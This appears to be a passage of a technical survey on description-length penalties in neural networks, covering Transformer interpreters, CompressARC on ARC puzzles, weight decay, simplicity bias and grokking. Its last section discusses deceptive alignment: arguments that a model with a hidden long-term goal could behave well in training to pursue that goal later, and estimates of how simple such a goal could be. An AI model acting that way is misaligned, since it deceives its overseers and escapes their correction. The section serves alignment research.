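A network's weights can take the place of the program if the networks can compute every computable function and, for each function f, at least one setting of the weights that computes f has a codeword of about K(f) bits. Other settings that compute f can have much longer codewords. This makes a universal code easier to design, since a network can usually compute the same function in a vast number of ways. It also means the code may be a poor way to compare networks trained without it, because their weights may have long codewords even if their functions are simple.

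A real Transformer has a fixed number of layers and a limited input length, so it can't compute every function. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of codes, one for each limit R on time and memory. The family is asymptotically optimal if the shortest message in each code is at most

the minimum over f of K_R(f) + L(data given f), plus a constant,

where K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f within the limits on every input. The constant must be the same for all limits and all data sets. As the limits rise, K_R(f) falls to K(f), and the bound falls to that of a universal code.

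### A program in the prompt

To prove that Transformers have such a family, Shaw and colleagues designed a Transformer that runs programs. A Transformer reads a sequence of tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They put a prompt of extra tokens before the input and train the embeddings of those tokens. One number in each of these embeddings holds one bit of a program, as 1 or −1. The rest of the weights form an interpreter that imitates the reference machine. The compiler ALTA generates all of these weights from a symbolic program.

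Each position in the sequence represents a cell on the machine's tapes. In every layer, the Transformer's attention heads, which move information between positions, fetch the symbols the machine is reading. A small network at each position then applies the machine's rule for those symbols, which may be to write a new symbol or move to a neighbouring cell. Each layer therefore carries out one step of the computation, and all the layers have the same weights because the machine follows the same rules at every step.

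Two more layers turn the machine's output into scores for the labels. To produce a score of 3/4, for example, the machine marks four positions, one holding the number 3 and the others holding 0. An attention head averages the four numbers.

Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long, and we allow it a million steps and 10,000 tape cells. The Transformer then has 1,000,002 layers and 10,000 prompt tokens. The first 1,000 tokens hold the program, and the machine never reads the program bits of the other 9,000. Raising the limits on steps and cells adds layers and prompt tokens, but the number of weights in the interpreter stays the same.

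The simplest prior for this Transformer gives probability 2^−n to the weights that hold a particular n-bit program, and zero to any weights that don't come from the compiler. The model's code length is then exactly n bits. If the code also had to describe the interpreter, its length would rise by a constant, as the translator between two programming languages adds a constant in the invariance theorem.

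This prior is enough for the proof but useless for training. Almost every setting of the weights has probability zero and therefore an infinite penalty, so gradient descent has no slope to follow from a random start.

### A smooth version with shared priors

For training, Shaw and colleagues use a variational code, in which Alice sends a distribution over the weights with a code length equal to its KL divergence from the prior. Their prior is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves, each with its own centre and width. Training adjusts the prior along with the weights, so Alice also has to send the prior's parameters, but the objective remains differentiable.

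The mixture matters because program bits have only two values. A prior with half its probability in a narrow peak at −1 and half in a narrow peak at 1 encodes each program bit in exactly one bit. A standard Gaussian prior needs more. If Bob reads each program bit from the sign of a weight, then by the KL formula given earlier, a weight whose sign is right 99.9% of the time takes at least 1.7 bits. For an error rate of one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 bits, so encoding a program would take more than twice its length.

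The 9,000 unused prompt tokens add no bits to the message, because their values don't affect the output and Alice can leave their distributions equal to the prior. The other numbers in the embeddings are the same for every prompt token, and a prior concentrated on those values encodes them without adding any bits. The whole prompt therefore takes 1,000 bits, the length of the program.

Two kinds of sharing keep the rest of the message from growing. All the prompt tokens share the same priors, so the number of prior parameters doesn't increase with the memory limit. All the layers share the same weights, so Alice sends the interpreter only once. If each of the million layers had its own weights and priors, the bound on the message's length would grow past any constant as the time limit increased. Shaw and colleagues prove that this sharing is sufficient, but other designs may also work.

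They also calculated how close more familiar methods come to this ideal. If Alice rounds the weights, shares them across layers and adjusts the length of the prompt to fit the program, she only needs to send that length in addition to the program. The length takes about 13 bits for a prompt of up to 10,000 tokens, so a 1,000-bit program needs 1,013 bits plus a constant. Without rounding, each bit of the program takes more than one bit to send. Without an adjustable length, the message grows with the full 10,000 tokens, and without shared layers it also grows with the number of layers.

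A short prompt in a fixed vocabulary is a code of this kind, which gives some theoretical support to methods that adapt a model by searching for a good prompt. But the proofs cover encoders, which are Transformers that read a whole input and classify it, and don't extend to pretrained language models.

Engineers usually scale Transformers by enlarging the layers instead of the prompt. Shaw and colleagues outline a construction that stores the program in the layers, but the number of weights then grows with the square of the program's length. Although the weight matrices are highly regular, writing them as products of thin matrices would not compress them effectively. A standard compression method could therefore give a long description to a network that computes a simple function.

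### The parity experiment

Shaw and colleagues tested the Gaussian mixture objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Transformers trained in the ordinary way can learn parity for the lengths they have seen but usually fail on longer strings. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits, and the test set had strings of 21 to 40 bits.

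They also used ALTA to compile a correct solution by hand. It moves along the string one position per layer and flips a running answer whenever it meets a 1, so the network needed 42 layers for the longest strings. This solution gives an upper bound on the minimum of the objective.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
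|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss only | not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-compiled | Variational | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The message from the random start is more than 3,000 times as long as the one for the hand-compiled network. It is also much longer than a message that lists the labels without a model, since 100,000 roughly balanced binary labels take only about 100,000 bits. Shaw and colleagues weighted the penalty close to the standard lambda of 1, so the training loss was nearly the same total that the table reports.

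These totals show that the search failed on parity, because the objective strongly favours the correct network over the one that training found. On Dyck-2, discussed in the previous section, the MDL score itself favoured a wrong network. The parity result doesn't prove that the objective's true minimum is correct on longer strings, since an even shorter description might fit the training strings and fail on longer ones.

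The optimiser in the table is Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Plain stochastic gradient descent found a slightly shorter model, at 2.4 million bits, but that model needed another 158,000 bits for the labels and labelled only 49.6% of the longer strings correctly, no better than guessing. Shaw and colleagues also had to start with narrow distributions over the weights, because the network did not learn to fit the data with wider ones. They didn't search all starting distributions or learning schedules.

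The hand-compiled network stores the parity algorithm in its layers instead of simulating a Turing machine, and it doesn't use its 20 prompt tokens. The experiment therefore tests whether the mixture objective works as a practical penalty, but provides little evidence about the interpreter in the proof.

### How the prior collapsed

To investigate the failure, Shaw and colleagues used a much smaller problem, in which a network with one hidden layer of 16 units had to copy four binary inputs to four outputs. The network's 148 weights and biases share a prior with three peaks. In a solution written by hand, every weight and bias is 20, −10 or 0.

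The hand-written solution takes 98.7 bits and makes no errors. Shaw and colleagues trained networks from random starts with five multipliers for the penalty. With the largest, the model's length fell to 3 bits, but the network got only 54% of the outputs right and the data took 2,640 bits. The best total was 337 bits, at a multiplier of 0.01. That network made no errors, but its total was more than three times that of the hand-written solution.

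The prior that suits the hand-written solution has separate narrow peaks at the three values, but the three bell curves in the learned priors merged into a single broad peak during training.

A broad peak makes the message longer because Alice has to specify where each weight lies within it. With separate peaks, she mostly has to specify which peak a weight belongs to, and the common values take few bits. In the hand-written solution, 120 of the 148 weights and biases are zero, so with a prior that matches those frequencies, she can encode each zero in about 0.3 bits.

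Random initialisation may encourage this collapse. The initial weights are spread out, so a broad prior describes them best, and once the prior is broad, clustering the weights does little to lower the objective. Shaw and colleagues call the collapse one potential cause of the poor optimisation, but they did not run an experiment that prevents it or show that it also happened in the 42-layer Transformer.

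### What the guarantee leaves open

Even with a perfect optimiser, the theorem would not guarantee anything about a particular network, because the additive constant includes the interpreter and the prior's parameters. If these take a million bits and the labels take 100,000, the bound doesn't show that the model describes the labels in fewer bits than a plain list. The constant becomes negligible only when the data are complex enough to need messages far longer than the constant itself.

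For a Transformer of fixed size, the theorem also constrains the lengths of only those functions that the imitated machine can compute within the limits, which are only some of the functions the network can compute. The imitation is slow, with one layer per step, and doesn't use a Transformer's ability to do many calculations in parallel. Shaw and colleagues therefore recommend flexible priors that aren't built around one machine, and treat the construction as a worst-case limit on the length of the message. They acknowledge that the parity network, which is small and has a simple task, is far from the setting where the guarantee is most meaningful.

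The guarantee also applies only at the minimum, so it doesn't limit the message length or test error for the weights at which training stops. The theory of near-minimum learners described earlier doesn't cover those weights either, because its positive result requires an excess of at most a fixed number of bits. On parity, the excess was at least 2.8 million bits.

### CompressARC: one network for each puzzle

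In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) used gradient descent to train networks on single puzzles with a description-length objective. Their system, CompressARC, solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "shrink the big object and give it the colour of the scattered dots". The solver gets two guesses at the output for a new input, and a guess is correct only if every cell is right.

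CompressARC trains a separate network for each puzzle, starting from random weights and using only that puzzle as data. The network has 76,000 weights and turns an array of random numbers, z, into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid in the puzzle, including the missing one. Liao and Gu reason that the shortest program that prints the known grids, whatever it prints for the missing one, will usually fill in the missing grid according to the puzzle's rule.

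The blog version of *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* derives the objective from a three-part message containing the network's weights, the array z and corrections to the network's output. The receiver would run the network on z and apply the corrections to recover the known grids exactly.

The corrections take as many bits as the cross-entropy on the known grids. The missing grid doesn't enter this term, so the network can output anything there.

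CompressARC penalises z by the KL divergence between a Gaussian that training adjusts and a standard Gaussian. This is a variational code for the network's input instead of its weights. In principle, Alice could send z by giving Bob the index of an entry in a random list they share. As with requential coding, producing the message would take exponential time, so CompressARC only minimises its expected length.

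The weights are the third part, and CompressARC's loss leaves out the number of bits needed to encode them. With a suitable Gaussian prior, that number would be approximately an L2 penalty. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless" because the weights would take so many bits. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around the benchmark, describes the loss as including a penalty on the weights, but the published algorithm minimises only the other two terms.

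The omission is large. *MADIL* (2025), which searches for discrete programs that solve the same puzzles, encodes a grid without a model by stating its height and width and then using log₂ 10 bits per cell. Five known 10 by 10 grids take about 1,660 bits this way, not counting their sizes. At one bit each, CompressARC's weights would take 76,000 bits, about 46 times as much. MADIL includes the model's length in its two-part code, but it doesn't train a network on the objective.

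Liao and Gu also found that weighting the corrections more heavily than the description length of z worked well, which amounts to setting lambda below 1 for the part of the description that the loss includes. CompressARC's loss therefore differs noticeably from the length of a complete program, although the argument for it starts from that length.

### What the built-in symmetries do

If the objective does not penalise the weights, the network might memorise the known grids in them and learn no rule, but the symmetries of its design make this much harder. The network is built to treat all colours except black alike, so exchanging red and blue in z exchanges them in the output. The example pairs are also treated alike, as are the rotations and reflections of a grid.

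A standard Gaussian z is also symmetric across the colours, so the network can't make red more likely than blue in a particular cell, whatever its weights are. For that cell to be red, z has to carry information about the colour, which increases the KL term. The increase is larger when z has to break more symmetry.

In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of a box on the side depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps, the network copied the dividing lines into the missing grid. After 200 steps, it filled the boxes with blobs of colour, and after 350 it mostly gave the boxes the right colours. When Liao and Gu examined z, only 4 of its 18 arrays still held any information. They found the positions of the lines and a table that matched colours to directions. There are 24 ways to match four colours to four directions, so the table needs at least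 4.6 bits, however many boxes there are.

The weights can still absorb some details. In another puzzle, the information in one array dropped sharply between steps 600 and 1,000, but the answer didn't change. Liao and Gu believe that this array had identified the light blue cells of the input and that the network then memorised them in its later layers. The measured description became shorter because information had moved into the weights, which the loss doesn't count.

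The design also includes operations made for these puzzles, such as shifting a grid by one cell or carrying a value along a row until a larger one replaces it. Liao and Gu used the benchmark's training puzzles to help choose these operations, though CompressARC doesn't train on those puzzles. The puzzles it can solve depend heavily on these operations. It can crop a grid, fill in gaps and connect dots with lines, but it can't count, rotate a shape or continue a pattern over a long distance. In one puzzle, it extended a pattern correctly for a few cells and then guessed the rest.

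Liao and Gu report no experiment that removes only the symmetries or only the KL term, so the separate contribution of each is unknown. Their closest comparison is with a U-Net, a standard network for images, which they also trained on one puzzle at a time. It solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles, compared with 20% for CompressARC. But the U-Net lacked all of CompressARC's distinctive parts: the symmetries, the array z, its KL penalty and the special operations. It also automatically failed any puzzle whose input and output grids had different sizes.

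Liao and Gu tried to give the U-Net some of CompressARC's symmetry by randomly transforming its grids, a common technique for images. The U-Net's accuracy on the training puzzles fell from 2.5% to 1%. This suggests that transformed examples alone can't replace CompressARC's design, but it doesn't show how CompressARC would perform without its symmetries.

### How good is 20%?

CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. With 1,000 guesses instead of two, it would have solved 33.75% of the evaluation puzzles, so for many puzzles the network produced the right answer during training but CompressARC didn't select it. It selects answers mainly by how often they appear and how confident the network is, not by a separate description length for each answer.

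The score is remarkable for a network that sees only one puzzle, but other systems had already scored higher. OpenAI's o3, a language model pretrained on internet data, reached 87.5% on a comparable set of puzzles in 2024. A search through hand-written rules, with no training, reached 40% on a private set. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) reports 60.4% for an image model trained only on ARC puzzles and then trained further on each test puzzle.

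Results from another small network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), raise doubts about how much of CompressARC's success comes from compression. HRM scored 40.3% after training on ARC puzzles alone. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that most of this performance came from training on the tasks used in the evaluation, and called the approach fundamentally similar to CompressARC's. A version of HRM trained only on those tasks still reached 31%. HRM doesn't minimise a description length, so training on the test puzzle's own examples may account for part of what Liao and Gu attribute to MDL. The comparison is loose, because HRM trained on many puzzles together and CompressARC trains on one at a time.

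### Objective, architecture and optimiser

CompressARC is also prone to a form of collapse. When an array in z that the solution needed lost all its information during training, Liao and Gu never saw it recover, and the network typically failed to find the right answer. They suggest that the amount of information in the array limits the training signal for the layers that read it, so once the array is empty, those layers stop learning to use it and the loss no longer favours refilling it. Keeping the information above a minimum didn't help, perhaps because the network learned too slowly to use it.

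The mixture prior lost its separate peaks in a similar way. A short description needs a place to store information and a network that can read it, and the penalty can remove the storage before the network has learned to read from it. In the four-input problem, the strongest penalty did this to the whole network, leaving a 3-bit model that had learned almost nothing. A weaker penalty avoids this but also reduces the pressure to find the short solution. Liao and Gu proposed a minimum that starts high and gradually falls to zero, but they had not tested it.

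CompressARC succeeds more often partly because its architecture already contains much of the short description. The architecture works like a reference machine in which moves, colours and directions are basic operations. Rules that use those operations have short codes close to where training starts, while a rule that requires counting may have no short code at all. Gradient descent has a much harder task with Shaw and colleagues' objective, because it has to discover reusable values and algorithms among ordinary Transformer weights.

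Liao and Gu defend their elaborate architecture by considering a program that prints the entire benchmark. The program contains the architecture only once but needs a new z for every puzzle, so a longer architecture can make the whole program shorter if it shortens the z's enough. The argument doesn't extend to the weights, because CompressARC trains a new set for each puzzle. For 400 puzzles, the program would have to contain about 30 million weights. Liao and Gu suggest sharing one set of weights across all the puzzles, with a small adjustment for each, but they did not try it because training all the puzzles in parallel would have slowed their research.

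The two systems test different parts of the penalised objective. CompressARC shows that gradient descent can find short, useful inputs to a network when the architecture suits the task and the penalty excludes the weights. On parity, the penalty included the weights, and two common optimisers failed to find a short description of them even though one existed. Shaw and colleagues suggest trying optimisers that use second derivatives, other schedules for the penalty, and priors that are less likely to collapse.

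## Does ordinary training already penalise complexity?

Ordinary training penalises complexity to some extent. Randomly initialised networks compute simple functions far more often than chance would suggest. Musat proved that in one idealised kind of network, the smallest weights that can compute a function grow with its Kolmogorov complexity, so weight decay acts as a complexity penalty. But the theorem concerns the best possible weights on a grid of permitted values. In the formal-language experiments, where weights could take almost any value, L2 penalties moved networks away from the correct rule.

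### The smallest weights that compute a function

Musat studies looped Transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly until the network signals that it has finished. The context grows by one position at every step, so memory is unlimited and the network can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. The norm is the sum of |w|^p over all the weights, which is the L1 penalty for p = 1 and the L2 penalty for p = 2. In its November 2026 version, the theorem states that

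smallest norm that computes f / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. For a function with a complexity of a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

Dividing by δ^p makes the norm close to a count of nonzero weights. Each nonzero weight is at least δ in size, so it adds at least 1 to the divided norm. If the divided norm is N, the network has at most N nonzero weights.

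The first half of the proof turns such a network into a program. We can remove every unit whose incoming weights are all zero, which leaves at most about N units and weight matrices with at most about N rows and columns. The program then lists the nonzero weights. Stating the column of each one takes log₂ N bits, while the row counts and the values take no more than a constant times N bits in total. Adding a fixed program that runs looped Transformers gives

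K(f) ≤ N log₂ N + a constant times N,

so N can't be much smaller than K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The second half shows how to store a program in a network. A single weight limited to the values 0 and δ holds little information, but the pattern of nonzero weights can hold a lot. There are about 2^81,000 ways to place 10,000 nonzero entries in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, so the pattern stores about 8 bits per nonzero weight. Larger and sparser matrices store more per nonzero weight, approaching log₂ n bits for an n-bit program. Musat adds a small circuit that reads the matrix one entry at a time, using a row counter and a column counter. Another fixed set of weights then simulates a universal machine to run the program.

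The formula becomes accurate only slowly as programs get longer. With the matrix sizes in the proof, a million-bit program takes about 375,000 nonzero entries, 7.5 times as many as the formula gives. A trillion-bit program still takes about twice as many as the formula gives. A bigger matrix would narrow the gap at a million bits, but it would also need a bigger reading circuit.

### Weight decay as a compressor

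The theorem has a corollary about training. Suppose we minimise the loss in bits plus a weight-decay strength times the norm, over looped networks of every size. Musat compares the resulting model with the best model under the universal prior, which minimises K(f) + L(data given f). As the tasks become more complex, the ratio of their two-part code lengths tends to 1, provided that the weight-decay strength is close to

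log₂(length of the best two-part code) / δ^p.

If the best code is a million bits long, the base-2 logarithm of its length is about 20. Each weight of the smallest size then adds 20 bits to the objective, roughly the number needed to specify the weight's position in the list from the first half of the proof. The penalty therefore approximates the length of a program.

This strength depends on the length of the best code, which no algorithm can compute in general. In practice, a rough guess may be enough, since guessing two million bits instead of one million raises the strength by only 5%.

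A more serious obstacle is that no algorithm can find the smallest norm for every string. Such an algorithm would give us a computable lower bound on K that grows without limit, which the proof of incomputability rules out. Weight decay therefore doesn't avoid the original difficulty. Musat's theorem covers only global minima, and it doesn't describe what gradient descent finds.

Even at the global minimum, the guarantee covers compression, not prediction. The selected function may not have the best code, and its excess code length can grow without limit as long as it grows more slowly than the total length. The guarantee from Li and colleagues for near-minimum learners therefore doesn't apply.

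### Circuit size in networks that don't loop

Most networks perform a fixed number of steps, so they can't run every program. The number of operations may be a more natural measure of complexity for them than program length. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates the size of circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates to the weights of residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input.

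These networks compute real numbers, which a circuit can only approximate, so Jacot measures how quickly the smallest circuit grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. For functions whose circuits may need to grow faster than 1/ε², an average of several functions is, up to a constant factor, no harder to approximate than the functions themselves are on average. This form of convexity makes smooth optimisation conceivable for a problem that otherwise seems to require searching through discrete circuits.

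In its simplest form, the norm in the result sums each weight's absolute value multiplied by how strongly the network's output responds to that weight, which makes it different from ordinary weight decay. If this sum is R, we can delete connections at random and rescale the rest, keeping about R²/ε² connections and an error near ε. The pruned network gives a small circuit. This argument is only a heuristic, and the rigorous proof uses a more complicated norm that is harder to differentiate.

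In the other direction, Jacot builds a residual network out of circuits. Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so if the smallest adequate circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising the norm might yield one with a million gates. The norm also depends on how smooth the function is, so it can be large for a function that jumps suddenly, even one that a tiny circuit can compute.

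Jacot does not prove that gradient descent reaches even an approximate minimum, and leaves that to future work. Circuit size also differs from Kolmogorov complexity when a short program has to run for a long time, because a circuit needs gates for every step.

### Simple functions and random weights

Networks can favour simple functions before training starts and without any penalty. Suppose that random weights compute a function f with probability P(f). We can use these probabilities to define a code, which describes f in about −log₂ P(f) bits, so

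K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c,

where c covers the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. A function that comes up often enough must therefore be simple. The reverse need not hold. Parity has a very short program, but Shaw and colleagues' Transformer did little better than chance on longer strings after ordinary training. For small functions, c may also exceed all the differences in complexity, so the size of the bias has to come from experiments.

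*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported an early test on random networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Every function that appeared with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. But the strength of the bias towards simple functions hardly changed with the distribution of the weights, so some other property of the networks could have explained why they generalise.

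Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the bias towards simple functions by changing the spread of the networks' random weights. The networks had ten layers of 40 units with tanh activations, and a wider spread of weights makes their behaviour chaotic. Each network took seven binary inputs, which have 128 combinations, so its function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one output per combination. There are about 3 × 10^38 such functions. The researchers sampled 100 million random networks and estimated each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure.

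With a weight scale of 1, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its Lempel-Ziv score. The number of functions with score K grows roughly as 2^K, so every level of complexity was about equally likely. With a weight scale of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that most random networks computed one of them.

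Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, stopped as soon as the training error reached zero, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. When the correct function was simple, the networks with a weight scale of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a scale of 8. Both did poorly when the correct function was complex.

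In another experiment, they discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. Raising the limit above the complexity of the correct function steadily increased the random learner's error. It made little difference to the networks with a weight scale of 1, because they rarely learned the more complex functions anyway. A hard limit is not the same as a penalty, but a penalty that excluded the same functions would have had little effect on these networks.

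The bias towards simplicity seems to come mainly from the architecture and the starting distribution rather than from gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues took the probability that a random network has a given level of complexity and multiplied it by an estimate of how often functions at that level fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexities of the trained networks.

The evidence from larger problems is less direct, because they were too large for the full calculation. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, increasing the weight scale or the number of layers raised the test error. Random networks with the larger weight scale also scored as more complex on a measure based on the density of decision boundaries. Mingard and colleagues expect other biases, including some from the optimiser, to matter for large language models.

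Musat doubts that random looped networks follow the universal prior when their weights are drawn independently. As the networks grow, if the expected number of nonzero weights rises without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever produces output or halts. To produce any output, a network needs at least one unit with both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight to the output, and such units become very rare as the network grows. With a million weights, of which 100 are nonzero on average, the proof shows that the chance of ever producing output or halting is at most 2%.

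The universal prior, in contrast, gives every short program a fixed positive probability. Musat calls the negative result partial, because networks with unlimited norm might still induce a sensible distribution over functions. The result doesn't contradict the experiments with seven inputs, since those networks always give an answer after ten layers.

### Complexity during grokking

Training with weight decay sometimes moves a network from memorisation to a general rule. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but solves new ones only after many more steps. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measured networks' complexity during this change. The study trained one- and two-layer Transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Each operation has 12,769 possible questions, and the training set contained 20%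 or 30% of them.

When the weight file was compressed directly, its compressed size barely changed during training, because random leftovers from initialisation and training dominated the file. DeMoss and colleagues therefore removed as much detail as they could while keeping the training loss within a set tolerance. They rounded the weights, replaced matrices with products of thinner ones where this saved space, and compressed the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from direct compression.

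In networks with weight decay or a stronger regulariser, measured complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the networks began to solve new questions. Without regularisation, it generally stayed high and the networks never generalised. The QuBD score described earlier fell at the same stage of a similar task. Detecting this pattern requires a good compressor, however. Rounding alone did not reveal it in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay.

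Weight decay alone may not penalise complexity enough, because it limits the size of the weights but not the information in their later digits. DeMoss and colleagues therefore add random noise to the weights at each training step, as Hinton and van Camp did.

Their regulariser also penalises the spectral entropy of each weight matrix. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. Dividing them by their sum gives fractions s₁, s₂ and so on, and the spectral entropy is

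H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + ...).

The exponential of H acts as an effective number of directions. It is 128 when 128 singular values are equal (H = 4.85) and 1 when only one is nonzero (H = 0). Unlike program length, H is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce it.

The full method combines this penalty, the noise and weight decay. It led to grokking on all four operations and produced less complex networks than weight decay alone. Part of that advantage comes from the way complexity was measured, because matrices with few effective directions compress to shorter files and the regulariser favours such matrices. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the entropy penalty from that of the noise. With training sets of only a few thousand examples, none of the networks was compressible enough to give a useful bound on test error.

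A simple solution may not last either. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Prakash and Martin in which test accuracy collapsed again after about ten million steps.

### Why L2 can still favour the wrong rule

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* argues from the formal-language experiments that correct solutions are not even local minima of the L1 and L2 objectives. This is compatible with Musat's theorem, mainly because those experiments did not restrict the weights to a coarse grid.

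A counter shows why the grid matters. Suppose it adds w for each a and subtracts exactly 1 for each b, so the correct value of w is 1. Suppose also that a wrong w adds 500(w − 1)² to the loss and the L2 penalty adds w². The sum is smallest at w = 0.998. The count is then off by 0.002 for every pair of symbols, which is harmless in short training strings but adds up to half a unit after 250 pairs. If w has to be a multiple of 0.1, the nearest smaller value is 0.9. Moving there would add 5 to the loss and reduce the penalty by only 0.19, so the weight stays at 1. The grid also prevents small weights from storing information in their later digits.

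Hardware limits precision, but the limit is too fine for the theorem to be informative about ordinary training. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit floating-point format is about 6 × 10^−8. With δ at that value and a best code of a million bits, the calibrated L2 penalty on a single weight of 1 would be about 6 × 10^15 bits, which is far stronger than any weight decay used in practice.

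Looping explains less of the difference, because the recurrent networks in the formal-language experiments also reuse their weights at every symbol, although they lack the growing memory needed to run any program. The activation functions may matter more. The hand-built LSTM needed large weights to control its gates, whereas Musat's networks make exact decisions with weights of 0, ±1 and ±δ. The weight norm needed to implement a correct rule can therefore depend on the architecture. Lan and colleagues accept that a different correct LSTM might have a better L1 or L2 score, though they think this unlikely.

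The languages are also far too simple for an asymptotic theorem. The theorem allows errors that become negligible only for very complex functions, but Abudy's correct networks took fewer than 1,000 bits to describe. We therefore can't use it to determine which of two such small networks should have the smaller norm.

Better calibration of the L1 strength would have helped in at least one case. For the correct Dyck-1 network, the model and data together take about 1,657 bits, which has a base-2 logarithm of 10.7. Musat's formula would therefore set the L1 strength to at least 10.7 for any δ up to 1. Ranking the correct network ahead of the one that L1 selected needed a strength of only about 3. On aⁿbⁿ, as noted earlier, no strength would have been enough.

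The task also affects what local search can achieve. In the grokking experiments, weight decay moved networks towards the correct rule. But there were only 12,769 possible questions, and an answer counted as correct if it had the highest score, so small errors in the weights need not have changed any answer. In a language with strings of unlimited length, small errors can accumulate until the network miscounts.

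An explicit penalty is therefore most likely to be redundant when the inputs have a fixed size and approximate outputs are good enough. It can help more when a rule must hold for inputs much longer than the training examples, provided it counts the precision of the weights as well as their size. Noisy weights might provide some of the same benefit with less computation, but DeMoss and colleagues tested them only on arithmetic with a fixed set of questions.

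## Would a complexity penalty make AI systems safer?

A complexity penalty could make AI systems safer or less safe, depending on whether a model with hidden goals has a longer or shorter description than an honest one. Researchers have argued for both possibilities, mostly on theoretical grounds.

The question arises because many models can fit the same training data but behave differently on other inputs. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) describes a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape work equally well on this data, but testing the network with the colours swapped shows that it sorts by colour.

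Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They worry that a model with some other goal might behave well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later, which they call deceptive alignment or scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems that are capable of it.

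A deceptive model and an honest one can give the same answers during training and so have the same loss. The penalty alone then determines which of them scores better on the objective, at any lambda above zero.

### Why the deceptive model might be simpler

Hubinger divides a capable model into a model of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal. Any model that does well on a hard enough task needs roughly the same world model and procedure, so the difference in description length comes from the goal. The description of an honest model has to specify what the developers want, in full or by pointing to the right part of the world model, which takes many bits if they want something complicated. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to behave as the developers want during training.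 It works out what they want while it is running, so the description of its own goal can stay short however complicated the task becomes.

Under a prior of 2^−length, a deceptive model that is 10 bits shorter than the honest one starts out 1,024 times as probable. Hubinger thinks developers might be able to offset a gap of that size, but a gap of 10,000 bits might force them to change training fundamentally. The actual gap is unknown. If the deceptive model is shorter, a stronger penalty makes the problem worse. At lambda = 2, the same 10-bit gap makes the deceptive model about a million times as probable.

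Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to describe the algorithm that the weights carry out, whereas K(f) depends only on a model's behaviour. A penalty on K(f) could therefore separate an honest model from a deceptive one only if they behave differently on some input, such as one that gives the deceptive model a chance to seize power.

### How many bits could a simpler goal save?

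Carlsmith finds discussions of simplicity in this debate "often problematically vague". The length of an algorithm in code depends on the programming language, and the constant in the invariance theorem may be larger than the difference in complexity between two goals. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters a network uses for an algorithm, since training has a limited supply of them. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability. Many deceptive models may be possible, but that doesn't show that any one of them has a short description.

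To estimate the most that a simpler goal could save, Carlsmith considers a language model with a trillion parameters. Suppose it uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, or one millionth of the model. Replacing a goal that complex with one that took a single parameter would save no more than that.

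The saving should be much smaller in practice, because a deceptive model also has to understand honesty to imitate it. Both models therefore contain the concept, and the honest one only needs a pointer that makes that concept its goal. If the world model contains 2^50 concepts, a pointer to any one of them takes at most 50 bits. Carlsmith assumes one parameter per bit, which makes the saving at most about one twenty-billionth of the model. If the intended goal is number 12,634 in a list of concepts and a suitable deceptive goal is among the first 100, the pointers take 14 and 7 bits, so the saving could be as small as 7 bits.

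A 50-bit saving is negligible as a share of the network's capacity, but how much it matters depends on how training selects models. An exact penalty at lambda = 1 depends on the absolute number of bits, so it would favour the deceptive model by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, however large the network is. Carlsmith's reassurance therefore applies more to ordinary training than to the ideal penalty.

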